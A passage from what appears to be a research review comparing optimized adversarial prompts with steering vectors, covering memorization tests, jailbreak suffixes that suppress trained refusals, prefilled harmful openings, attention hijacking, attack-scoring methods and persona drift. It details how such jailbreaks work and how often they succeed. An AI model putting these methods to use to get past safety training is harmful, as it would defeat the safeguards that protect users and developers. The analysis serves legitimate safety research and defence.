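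This matters for comparing prompts with steering, because an activation of 2,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold as many bits as 2,100 tokens. Some of a steering vector's advantage over a ten-token prompt may therefore come from size alone. However, Fort chose those numbers freely to suit one target, whereas an ordinary steering vector comes from averages over examples.

Fort's rate also describes what his attacks achieved, not the minimum any attack would need. If a token prompt needed at least 16 bits for each bit of output it controlled, forcing ten random tokens would take at least 160 prompt tokens. The best program in *Claudini* came close to forcing ten with a 15-token prompt.

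### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned prompt length into a test of what a model has stored. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = (tokens in the target) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model print the target under greedy decoding).

If an eight-token prompt can force a 24-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 3. A request to repeat the sentence is longer than the sentence, so its ratio is below 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text from the training data as memorized if its ratio exceeds 1, reasoning that the model's weights must hold whatever the shorter prompt could not. They acknowledge that a request to count from 1 to 1,000 is an exception, because the model computes the much longer reply and need not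 have stored it. They leave such cases aside because their interest is in copyright.

The estimated ratio of output length to prompt length comes from repeated runs of the greedy coordinate gradient search. The first run started with five random tokens. Each success was followed by a run with one token fewer, and each failure by a run with five more. This finds a short prompt but not necessarily the shortest, so the measured ratio may be too low. The main results are for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public training data.

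| Target text | Average ratio | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | between quotations and news | some |
| News sentences published after training | below 1 | none |
| 100 random token strings | below 1 | none |

The search could still force the news sentences and the random strings, but only with prompts at least as long as the targets. For the random strings, a counting argument nearly guarantees this result, whatever the model has learned. A ratio above 1 requires a prompt at least one token shorter than the target, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such prompts can force at most about one string in 32,000. The chance that they can force even one of 100 random strings is therefore at most about 0.3%.

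The news sentences are more informative, because counting does not rule out short prompts for ordinary English. They still did not compress, which suggests that Pythia-1.4B cannot predict enough of an unfamiliar sentence for a shorter prompt to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with a random search that uses no gradients. But that search was slightly weaker than the first, and a stronger one might still find shorter prompts.

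The researchers report that they never saw compression of text from outside the training data. Their paraphrased quotations make this less clear. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases for the experiment, so few of them are likely to have been in the training data word for word, yet 11% had a compression ratio above 1, meaning that a prompt shorter than the paraphrase could produce it. Presumably a model that has memorized a quotation needs less prompting to produce a close variant.

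The threshold of 1 is also a choice, since ordinary compression programs shorten English without having memorized any particular sentence. When Schwarzschild and colleagues required a higher ratio than SMAZ, a compression program designed for short texts, achieved on the same text, far fewer texts counted as memorized.

### A quotation from after the cutoff

Cooper and colleagues tested the method on two quotations with Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The first was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which is all over the internet. The second was a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about being allowed to think of the worst scenario but then having to act on it. Llama 2 cannot have memorized Brunson's remark, because he made it after the model was trained.

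| Target | Target length | Prompt found | Ratio | Target words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky, before the cutoff | 17 tokens | 14 tokens | 1.21 | no |
| Brunson, after the cutoff | 23 tokens | 22 tokens | 1.05 | yes |

Both passed. The search had found a prompt one token shorter than Brunson's remark, partly by putting words from the remark into the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues' introductory example has the same flaw, since their four-token prompt for a line from *Hamlet* contains the line's opening words. Nothing in the search prevents this, because it selects prompts only for how likely they make the target, and including pieces of the target is a good way to make it likely.

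Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every token it shares with the target, though they haven't tested this. Counting a single reused token twice would lower Brunson's ratio to exactly 1, so it would no longer pass, while Gretzky's would stay at 1.21. But the penalty would miss indirect hints, such as the number words and Roman numerals that Gubri and colleagues had to ban from their strings. Prompt length is a cruder measure, but it limits every form of hint equally.

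The Brunson result shows that passing the test is not enough to prove memorization, though Llama 2 could still have memorized the Gretzky line. Cooper and colleagues propose applying the same procedure to training text and to similar text from after the training cutoff, then attributing only the difference in results to memorization. This cancels out anything that helps equally with both kinds of text, such as copying, predictability or an effective search.

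They ran this test at scale with ordinary prompts, giving OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages, 5,000 from its training data and 5,000 written later, and checking whether greedy decoding continued each one exactly. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. A capable model could therefore have produced about a quarter of the apparently memorized continuations by prediction alone. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that contained older text.

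Length mattered even more when they scored each continuation's probability instead of looking for exact matches. They set the threshold so that only about one later passage in 1,000 would clear it by chance. The threshold was 0.95 for ten-token continuations but only 0.0000089 for 50-token ones, because a model almost never gives even that much probability to an exact 50-token text it has not seen. A forced ten-token string can therefore be weak evidence of memory even when the model is nearly certain to output it.

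### Scoring against the target and generating freely

A program can check whether a prompt produces the target text by letting the model generate freely, so that each new token depends on the tokens the model has just written. It can also use teacher forcing, which means supplying the target text and checking at every position whether the model's most probable next token matches the target's. Teacher forcing is much faster because one run of the model covers the whole target. The search's loss function also uses teacher forcing.

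In exact arithmetic, a perfect score under teacher forcing guarantees success in free generation. If the model's first token matches the target's, the model gets the same input at the second step as it did under teacher forcing, and so on to the end. A partial score guarantees much less. If 19 of 20 tokens match but the first does not, free generation departs from the target at the first token, and the other 19 matches may never occur.

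Greedy decoding and teacher forcing round numbers slightly differently when run on a computer. Schwarzschild and colleagues defined success by greedy decoding, but their released program tested it by teacher forcing and stopped at the first complete match. The program often accepted prompts that put a target token only just ahead of its nearest rival, so a tiny rounding difference could change the model's choice. Cooper and colleagues ran the program on eight targets with each of two Llama 2 models. In 11 of the 16 runs, a prompt marked as successful failed to reproduce the target when the model generated freely. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that this affected the published ratios, because they had no access to the results behind them.

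To get around the problem, they loosened the test for success. A prompt now succeeded if the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities under teacher forcing was at least 0.9. Both quotations in the table above passed this looser test, not the original one. Cooper and colleagues describe such a prompt as one that would reproduce the target with high probability under sampling, but the test guarantees less than that. At the 0.9 minimum, the whole 17-token Gretzky line has a probability of only about 17%, and Brunson's 23-token remark about 9%, though the actual probabilities may be higher. The test also allows one token to be quite improbable if the others are nearly certain, so it doesn't ensure that greedy decoding prints the text.

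The Brunson prompt is therefore good evidence that a short prompt can make an unfamiliar sentence very likely, but weaker evidence that it forces the exact sentence. This doubt does not apply to the results of Geiping and colleagues or Gubri and colleagues, who sampled actual replies. It also does not apply to those of Bhargava and colleagues, who tested single next tokens, for which sampling a reply and scoring against the target are the same check. The losses in *Claudini* are open to the doubt because they come from scoring against the target.

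### What a forced string is evidence of

When the prompt has ample room to specify the target, as with the 15-digit number, success is evidence that a meaningless-looking string can select the model's output. This is a weakness, and a serious one when the string also overrides the developer's instructions, as in the refund case. But because the searcher chose the content, the result doesn't show that the model had stored the number, was already likely to produce it, or would produce anything like it without the string.

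When a prompt much shorter than its target makes a model produce that target, this is evidence that the model memorized it, provided that similar text from outside the training data does not compress equally well. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2-chat that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They found that prompts shorter than the text could still elicit nearly as much of the books as before this training. They also searched for prompts using only the goal of making the model begin its reply affirmatively. These prompts drew out 57% of the correct answers to Harry Potter questions from the original model and 50% from the one trained to forget. Because the search never used the correct answers, the prompts could not have supplied them.

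Universal strings raise a similar issue, since a string optimized on a handful of inputs may contain hints that suit only those inputs. Yu and colleagues prove that success on the inputs used in a search carries over to new ones when there are many more inputs than tokens in the prompt. For a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000, their formula requires about 176,000 inputs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the two success rates differ by at most ten percentage points. Nobody optimizes a string on that many inputs. The guarantee covers the worst possible model, and strings often carry over after far fewer inputs, but in practice only a test on new inputs can show that they do.

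Attacks on safety training usually resemble the second Harry Potter test more than the 15-digit number. The search looks for a prompt that makes the model begin with a few agreeable words, and the model supplies the rest of the reply, including any harmful content.

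## Optimized strings that override trained refusals

Attacks on trained refusals are the strongest evidence that optimized strings give broad control, because the search never specifies most of the reply. The strength of that evidence depends on why a short opening to the reply has such a large effect, and on what researchers count as a successful attack.

### Aiming at an agreeable opening

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wanted one string that would make a chat model comply with any harmful request placed before it. They searched for a string that would make the model begin its response by agreeing and restating the request. They reasoned that if a string puts the model in a "state" where this opening is more likely than a refusal, the model will probably go on to write the answer. They didn't target a complete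 harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, the chosen one may be unlikely for that particular model, and an answer to one request doesn't suit the next.

Restating the request in the target keeps the search focused on strings that make the model answer that request. If the target were a single word of agreement, the search might settle on a string that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, because the model would readily produce the same word in response.

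The tests used AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of 500 harmful sentences and 500 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if it made the model print the exact sentence or make a reasonable attempt at the request. Deciding whether an attempt was reasonable sometimes took human judgement.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence, with a separate string for each | 88% | 57% |
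| Any compliant reply, with a separate string for each request | 99% | 56% |
| Any compliant reply to 100 new requests, with one string optimized on 25 others | 98% | 84% |

The strings had 20 tokens and the sentences averaged 16, so the first row is another case where the prompt was long enough to specify the whole output. In the other two rows, the model supplied the content. On Llama-2, the shared string did better on new requests than the separate strings did on the requests they were made for. This suggests that many of the failures in the second row happened because the search missed strings that would have worked, since a shared string that works on a request could also have served as that request's separate string.

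Zou and colleagues then tested strings optimized on open models against commercial models of the time, using 388 requests. At least one of several strings succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% to Anthropic's Claude 1 and 2.1% to Claude 2. The best single short string succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% to GPT-4. A plain instruction to begin in an agreeable way succeeded on only 5.7% and 13.1%, so asking for such an opening does not fully explain the strings' effect.

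These rates are out of date. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that two versions of the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, and suggested that developers may have trained newer models against such strings. The better searches in *Claudini* still overcame the training of some newer open models, though on narrower targets than a full harmful reply.

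### A changed internal variable or a thin layer of training

One explanation is that a string changes a general state inside the model that controls whether it refuses, and the whole reply follows from that change. The refusal direction is an obvious candidate for this state, since removing it largely stopped 13 chat models from refusing. If this explanation is right, a string and a steering vector change the same state by different means.

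The other explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a string only needs to get the model past those tokens, and the model then continues much as it would have before safety training. The attack would show that refusal is easy to get around, but it would be weak evidence about behaviours that don't depend on the opening words.

Most of the evidence for this second explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then took the base model, which had no chat or safety training, and had it continue replies that already began with a refusal. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the base model's replies harmful without such an opening, 16.4% with "I cannot", and 2.1% with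 "I apologize, but I cannot". A model with no safety training can thus look almost as safe as a trained one if its replies are made to start with a refusal.

Next, they measured where in a reply the chat model and the base model differ. At each token of a harmful answer, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)),

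where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, p is the chat model's probability and q is the base model's. D is zero when the two agree completely. As a made-up example with only two possible tokens, suppose the chat model gives an apology 99% and the base model gives it 10%. D is then about 2.2. In both the Llama and the Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

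They also skipped the optimized string and placed the first tokens of a harmful answer directly in the model's reply. Without these tokens, Llama-2-7B-chat almost never gave a harmful reply. With five tokens, 42.1% of replies were harmful, so five tokens undid most of the effect of safety training. With 40 tokens, 57.0% were harmful, not far below the base model's 68.6%. The other 43% were still not harmful, so the training may have had some effect deeper in the reply. However, a reply can also be harmless because it is muddled or incomplete.

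The usual training methods make this pattern likely. People who write example replies for a model to imitate do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on scores for replies it wrote itself. Once it reliably starts with an apology, it rarely produces harmful openings, so it gets little training in recovering from them.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 256 unnatural examples. Many of these start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. If shallow training were the whole explanation, this fine-tuning should have stopped optimized strings as well as supplied openings.

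| Attack on Llama-2-7B-chat | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized strings, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Optimized strings, the collection of 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The repair almost eliminated the attacks that supply an opening, but optimized strings still succeeded nearly one time in five. Shallow training therefore explains much of the optimized strings' success. The remaining successes could occur because the strings do more than force an opening, or because the repair was too small, since it used few examples and started from a model that had already finished its safety training.

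A second experiment is further evidence that the first few tokens matter. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing token probabilities, strong for the first five tokens and weak for later ones, the same fine-tuning raised the rate to only 4.6%.

The problem persisted after Llama-2. Direct preference optimization is a common method that trains a model to prefer one reply over another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared it with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. The paper measured how strongly each method suppresses unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a reply. Averaged across three models, the staged version scored 9.0 and the standard method scored 3.3. The staged version also made the models more resistant to supplied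 openings.

### One string and the refusal direction

The evidence about a general internal variable comes from activations. Arditi and colleagues ran the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They ran each request alone, then with an optimized string after it, and then with a random string of the same length, to check that the effect didn't come just from adding text. In each run they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the reply. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when two vectors point the same way.

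The similarity to the refusal direction was high for the harmful requests and stayed high when a random string followed them. With the optimized string, it fell sharply to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests. At that position, the string had nearly the effect on the refusal direction that a steering vector would be designed to have.

Arditi and colleagues also traced how this happened. Each attention step has several heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens separately and adds a vector to the activation. They examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Normally these heads gave most of their weight to the request. When the optimized string followed the request, much of that weight moved to the string, and the heads' contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

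This account of how strings work rests on measurements of one string on one model. Arditi and colleagues generated 100 strings of 20 tokens, each optimized on a single harmful request, and found one that worked across a wide range of requests. They say they would have preferred to study more, but had difficulty finding strings that were universal or that transferred between models. A string that works on many requests is also the one most likely to act on something general in the model, so the other 99 might work differently.

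It is also unclear what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal, and they mention an earlier study which found that optimized strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. If models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" separately, a string could suppress the refusal direction and leave the representation of harmfulness intact.

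*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) makes this separation more plausible. It inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through a reply and found that the activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as the reply went on. The activations of ordinary reply tokens showed this much less. A model well into a harmful answer can therefore still carry information that the answer is harmful, yet continue writing it.

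### More than a thousand strings

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) repeated the attention analysis on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 strings for Gemma2-2B, each optimized on one request, and 100 each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the Gemma strings on 741 harmful requests and graded the replies with a classifier that Souly and colleagues had trained to judge content. Most of these strings worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Strings can therefore work on requests they were not optimized for, but how many varies greatly, and the broadly effective string that Arditi and colleagues studied was probably not typical.

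To find out which later tokens needed to attend to the optimized string, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the string from one group of tokens or another. The most important group was the template, the few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. Nearly every attack failed when the template's attention to the string was blocked.

This result alone could mean that the string only supplies an agreeable opening, since a model that never agrees never answers. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place. Blocking the same connection still made most of the attacks fail, with a failure rate above 60% for most strings. Supplied openings also worked better with an optimized string than with a row of exclamation marks. In some failed attacks, the model agreed to help and then refused in the next sentence.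 An agreeable opening therefore does not guarantee an answer, and the more effective strings do more than produce that opening.

Optimized strings act through a small part of the prompt, the few template tokens just before the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests and copied the attention outputs at these tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This turned most of the failures into successes. Copying the outputs for the first few reply tokens as well helped slightly more. The test measured whether the attack succeeded, not how long its influence lasted.

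They then measured how far a string takes over those positions. Their dominance score is the share of an attention step's output at the last template token that comes from a given part of the prompt:

dominance = (contribution · total) / (total · total).

Suppose the attention step adds the vector (4, 0), of which the string contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −1) and everything else (0.5, 0). The string's dominance is 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 12.5%. The scores for all parts add up to 100%.

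Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the optimized strings' contribution was more than 1.5 times that of other added text, including handwritten prompts that try to persuade a model to comply. In some layers, the string supplied almost the whole output. Strings that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.55 across 350 strings at the layer where the link was strongest, which leaves most of the differences between strings unexplained. The link persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attacks that had ended in refusal, so it wasn't just a by-product of success.

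A defence based on the same measurements gives better evidence of cause. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the largest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text at the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their size. The success rate on a set of attack prompts, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence, fell to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about two percentage points or less. Since the defence does not need to know which tokens belong to the string, the drop in attack success is hard to explain unless the attacks depend on unusually strong attention.

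The study extends Arditi and colleagues' finding about attention to many strings and three models, although the blocking and copying experiments used mainly Gemma2-2B. It does not settle their finding about the refusal direction. Dominance measures how much a string contributes but not the direction in which it pushes, and Ben-Tov and colleagues left open how the two relate. They found that the dominance score gave similar results when a single direction, calculated from the difference between successful and failed attacks, replaced each prompt's own attention output. This is consistent with different strings pushing activations in similar directions, as a common steering vector would.

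The two explanations are compatible. A string can affect a general variable as the reply begins, and safety training can be shallow enough that what happens at that point largely determines the rest of the reply.

### What counts as a success

A reported attack success rate depends heavily on how the experimenters score replies. The simplest method is phrase matching, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list of standard refusals. But a reply can avoid all of those phrases and still be off topic, incoherent or too vague to use.

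Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT to measure whether a reply would actually help someone who wanted to cause harm. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an evasive reply with the lowest ratings. Souly and colleagues checked this scoring against the median ratings of five people, who scored 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated success by 0.484 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.012. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of attack methods had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so it tended to favour methods that people rated lower.

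They suggested that the gap arises because attacks that overcome refusal often make the reply worse. To test this, they applied 37 attack methods to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that any drop in score reflected lost ability rather than refusal. They also applied the methods to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods that best avoided refusals tended to reduce performance the most. Many of the 37 methods disguise or rewrite the request, so the result doesn't show how much a short optimized string reduces performance. Zou and colleagues had seen a mild version of the problem with strings. When they joined three strings into one, their success rate on GPT-4 fell to 24.2%, partly because the model more often asked the user to clarify the request.

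In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used more than one method to score optimized strings on 50 AdvBench requests. Their content grader was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. They also scored the same requests without an attack.

| Model | Phrase matching, no string | Phrase matching, with string | Content grader, no string | Content grader, with string |
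|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 34% | 0% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 90% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 74% | 0% | 28% |

On Vicuna, the strings raised the success rate by 60 percentage points according to phrase matching, but by only ten points, or five requests out of 50, according to the content grader. A third method, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave rates of 4%, 36% and 24% with the strings. The strings still had an effect under every method, since Llama 2 and Qwen3 gave no harmful answers without them according to the content grader. But many of the successes under phrase matching are only replies that lack an apology, which is the part of the reply that the search aimed at. For broad control, it matters whether the model then does what the user asked.

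Nguyen and colleagues measured these rates on three small models. They did not check their grader against human ratings or repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary. Their rates also do not correct those that Zou and colleagues reported, because the two studies ran different searches.

The number of attempts also matters. If each reply to a request has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, it reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without a string, 100 times each, using ordinary random sampling. For every request, phrase matching found at least one reply that didn't refuse. The content grader found a harmful reply for half of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, put the figure at about 42%. A single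 reply with a string had succeeded on 18%. Comparing 100 attempts with one is uneven, but it shows that a string works partly by raising the probability of replies that the model already gives occasionally.

Shallow safety training would produce this pattern, because random sampling occasionally skips the refusal opening, and little then stops the model from complying. Qi and colleagues found that varying the sampling settings drew harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-chat on 84.3% of one collection of requests. After they trained the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, the rate was 1.0%.

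## Whether a prompted change of behaviour lasts

Studies of attacks on refusals usually grade one reply to one request. A steering vector that stays on also affects every later reply, so a comparison with steering has to grade the prompted model's later replies as well.

Suppose an experimenter finds a string that makes a chat model flatter a user who has pasted in a poem. To count as lasting behaviour, the flattery should continue through a long reply and appear when other users paste in essays or business plans. It should also persist several messages later, when the conversation has moved on to recipes, and after a request for blunt criticism. A string that only forces the sentence "What a wonderful poem" might produce the same opening but fail all of these tests.

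Most searches don't test whether a change in behaviour lasts, because the usual loss covers only the target's tokens. With a ten-token target, the model's probabilities for the eleventh token have no effect on which string the search keeps. Two strings that make the target equally likely get the same score, even if one keeps the model flattering the user throughout a conversation and the other stops working after a sentence. A longer target doesn't solve the problem, since it only adds more fixed text. The problem is smaller for attacks on refusals, because a chat model that has begun to agree often goes on to comply. However, there is no reason to expect every behaviour to follow so readily from its opening words.

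### After the forced text ends

Geiping and colleagues noticed that many of their strings left a bracket or quotation mark open. The model printed the forced text, closed the bracket and then often went back to its normal behaviour. They think the open bracket makes it less clear where the user's text ends and the model's own begins, so the model continues the user's message as if it were unfinished.

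Examples of forced swearing show that a model can return abruptly to its trained behaviour. One string made LLaMA-2-7b-chat swear in every sampled reply, but in the printed reply it then apologized and declined the request. After a forced insult, LLaMA-2-13b-chat called the conversation a safe and respectful space. The experimenters counted both as successes, although the trained behaviour came back within a few tokens.

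The model did not always recover. When a string forced it to make a false statement about who is president, it went on to add to that statement. A language model tends to continue a text consistently, so a false statement can affect later text just by being in the context. This kind of persistence depends on what the forced text says, and a few words of profanity give the model little to build on.

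In another experiment, the string's influence lasted much longer. Geiping and colleagues wanted to make LLaMA-2-7b-chat write endlessly, which would waste a chat service's computing power. They optimized a 64-token string to make the model repeat a two-word greeting 24 times. Ordinary replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. With the string, the average rose to 6,019 tokens, and to 14,613 under greedy decoding. The model didn't keep repeating the greeting, but once it had left the normal chat format, it kept producing gibberish.

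So a short string can affect a model for thousands of tokens, but here the lasting effect was a failure to stop rather than a behaviour that anyone had specified. The gibberish probably continued because each new token became part of the context for the next. Both observations suggest that these strings produced an output without giving the model a new disposition.

The model's returns to normal are limited evidence that no string could cause a lasting change. The searches did not reward anything the model wrote after the target text, so a return to normal is unsurprising. Geiping and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and the endless reply comes from one string on one model from 2023.

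### Searching for a behaviour instead of a text

A search can also look for prompts that produce a described behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the investigator, to write such prompts for Llama-3.1 8B. They described each behaviour with a question about the reply, such as whether it supports a particular misconception, and the answer that would count as success. A judge model read the whole reply and estimated how likely that answer was.

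Replies to prompts are easy to collect, so the researchers first gathered prompts with the target's replies and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. They then had it write several prompts for each goal and trained it to prefer those that worked better. The investigator often ended up asking the target to repeat the desired text, so later rounds of training penalized strategies it had already found.

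The researchers ran two tests of described behaviours, one with 3,600 descriptions based on common misconceptions and the other with 3,804 descriptions of unusual behaviour, such as intrusive thoughts followed by repetitive actions. GPT-4o had extracted the second set from a diagnostic manual of mental disorders. The researchers drew 25 prompts for each description and counted a success if any of them worked.

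| Investigator | Misconceptions | Unusual behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to guess prompts from replies | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| After the full training | 85.2% | 80.7% |

With 75 prompts per description, the success rate for misconceptions rose to 93%. More attempts raise the rate, as with repeated sampling. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% would be enough to reach 85% in 25 attempts. The target model also served as the judge, so it may have counted some replies as successes that didn't really show the behaviour.

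Unlike most optimized strings, the prompts are readable. To elicit the belief that red makes bulls angry, one prompt asks which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. Another, meant to elicit the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, is a first-person account of having just been bitten. The model continued the story with invented biology. This is weak evidence of a false belief, because the prompt had already set up the fiction.

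Readable prompts may also transfer better between models, as plain instructions do. The investigator's prompts for overcoming refusals were found on Llama-3.1 8B. They worked on 98% of 50 requests to the much larger Llama-3.3 70B, but on at most 28% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This work goes beyond forcing a model to produce a particular string, since the judge scores a complete reply that nobody wrote in advance. But the method still relies on fixed texts, because the investigator first writes a reply that fits the description and then looks for a prompt that would produce it. When the researchers skipped this intermediate reply and trained directly on the judge's score, the results were significantly worse. Each prompt was also written for one description in one exchange, so the success rates are evidence about whole replies but not about later turns or other inputs.

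Single, readable prompts can also bring out unexpected behaviour in newer models. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour in six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Some are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. Others are merely odd, as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. The researchers sampled many replies to each prompt and found that the behaviour appeared in anywhere from 1% of replies to nearly all of them. A prompt that produces a behaviour 1% of the time reveals a risk, especially for a model with millions of users, but it gives the person typing it little control.

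They also found that automated searches exploit any gap in the description. An early version of their judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. People therefore reviewed transcripts in several rounds, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions until its labels matched the reviewers'. Li and colleagues' rates for unusual behaviours would be more convincing after a similar check.

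Two other methods search more widely. Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming (2026) looks for categories of ordinary queries that make a model depart from its intended character, partly because prompt optimization tends to find specific inputs that real users are unlikely to type. A category that reliably produced a behaviour would be better evidence of breadth than a single prompt. *BLOOM-WILT* has an auditor model revise its conversational strategy after seeing how earlier attempts scored. It did better than a baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, but it also intervenes on the output side, so these results do not show how much the prompts achieved by themselves.

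### How a prompted character fades

Developers often use the system prompt to give a model a persona (a character or professional role) that they want it to keep. If even these instructions fade, there is less reason to expect lasting effects from an adversarial string that wasn't designed to produce them.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models ranged from 4-billion-parameter open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assigned them eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and compared the results with those of the same models without a persona. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as travel plans and recipes, in the other half.

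The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions at each one, because running every question through its own long conversation would have taken too much computation. They could then compare the model's answers to the same question after short and long histories.

As the conversations grew longer, the models showed less knowledge of their characters, matched the characters' style less closely and stayed in character less consistently. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and toward those of the model without a persona. The models fell out of character faster when the user asked for ordinary help than when the user interviewed the character. A plausible reason is that interview answers add in-character text to the context, while recipes and itineraries dilute it.

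The persona instruction was still in the context at the end, and the longest conversations stayed well within the models' input limits, so keeping an instruction available to the model is not enough to keep its effect constant. Refusals followed the same pattern. Models with a persona at first answered more harmful questions than models without one, but they refused more as the conversation went on and converged on the models without a persona. A language model did most of the grading, and its agreement with one of the researchers on 250 ratings was substantial but not perfect.

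Models can drift without being assigned a persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that conversations between two models mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of the models on each other.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this kind of drift inside three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They had the models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the activations over each role's replies. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the models' ordinary, helpful replies to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. How far an activation lies along this axis, called its projection, indicates how close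 the model is to its default character.

A second language model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and with three different models playing the user.

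Lu and colleagues found that the text of the latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the most recent message and much less on its previous position. If so, each message largely sets the position again, rather than the model simply carrying a changed character forward, and a conversation drifts because successive messages keep pulling in the same direction. However, the effect of the latest message can't be cleanly separated from that of the earlier conversation, because the user's messages also respond to what came before.

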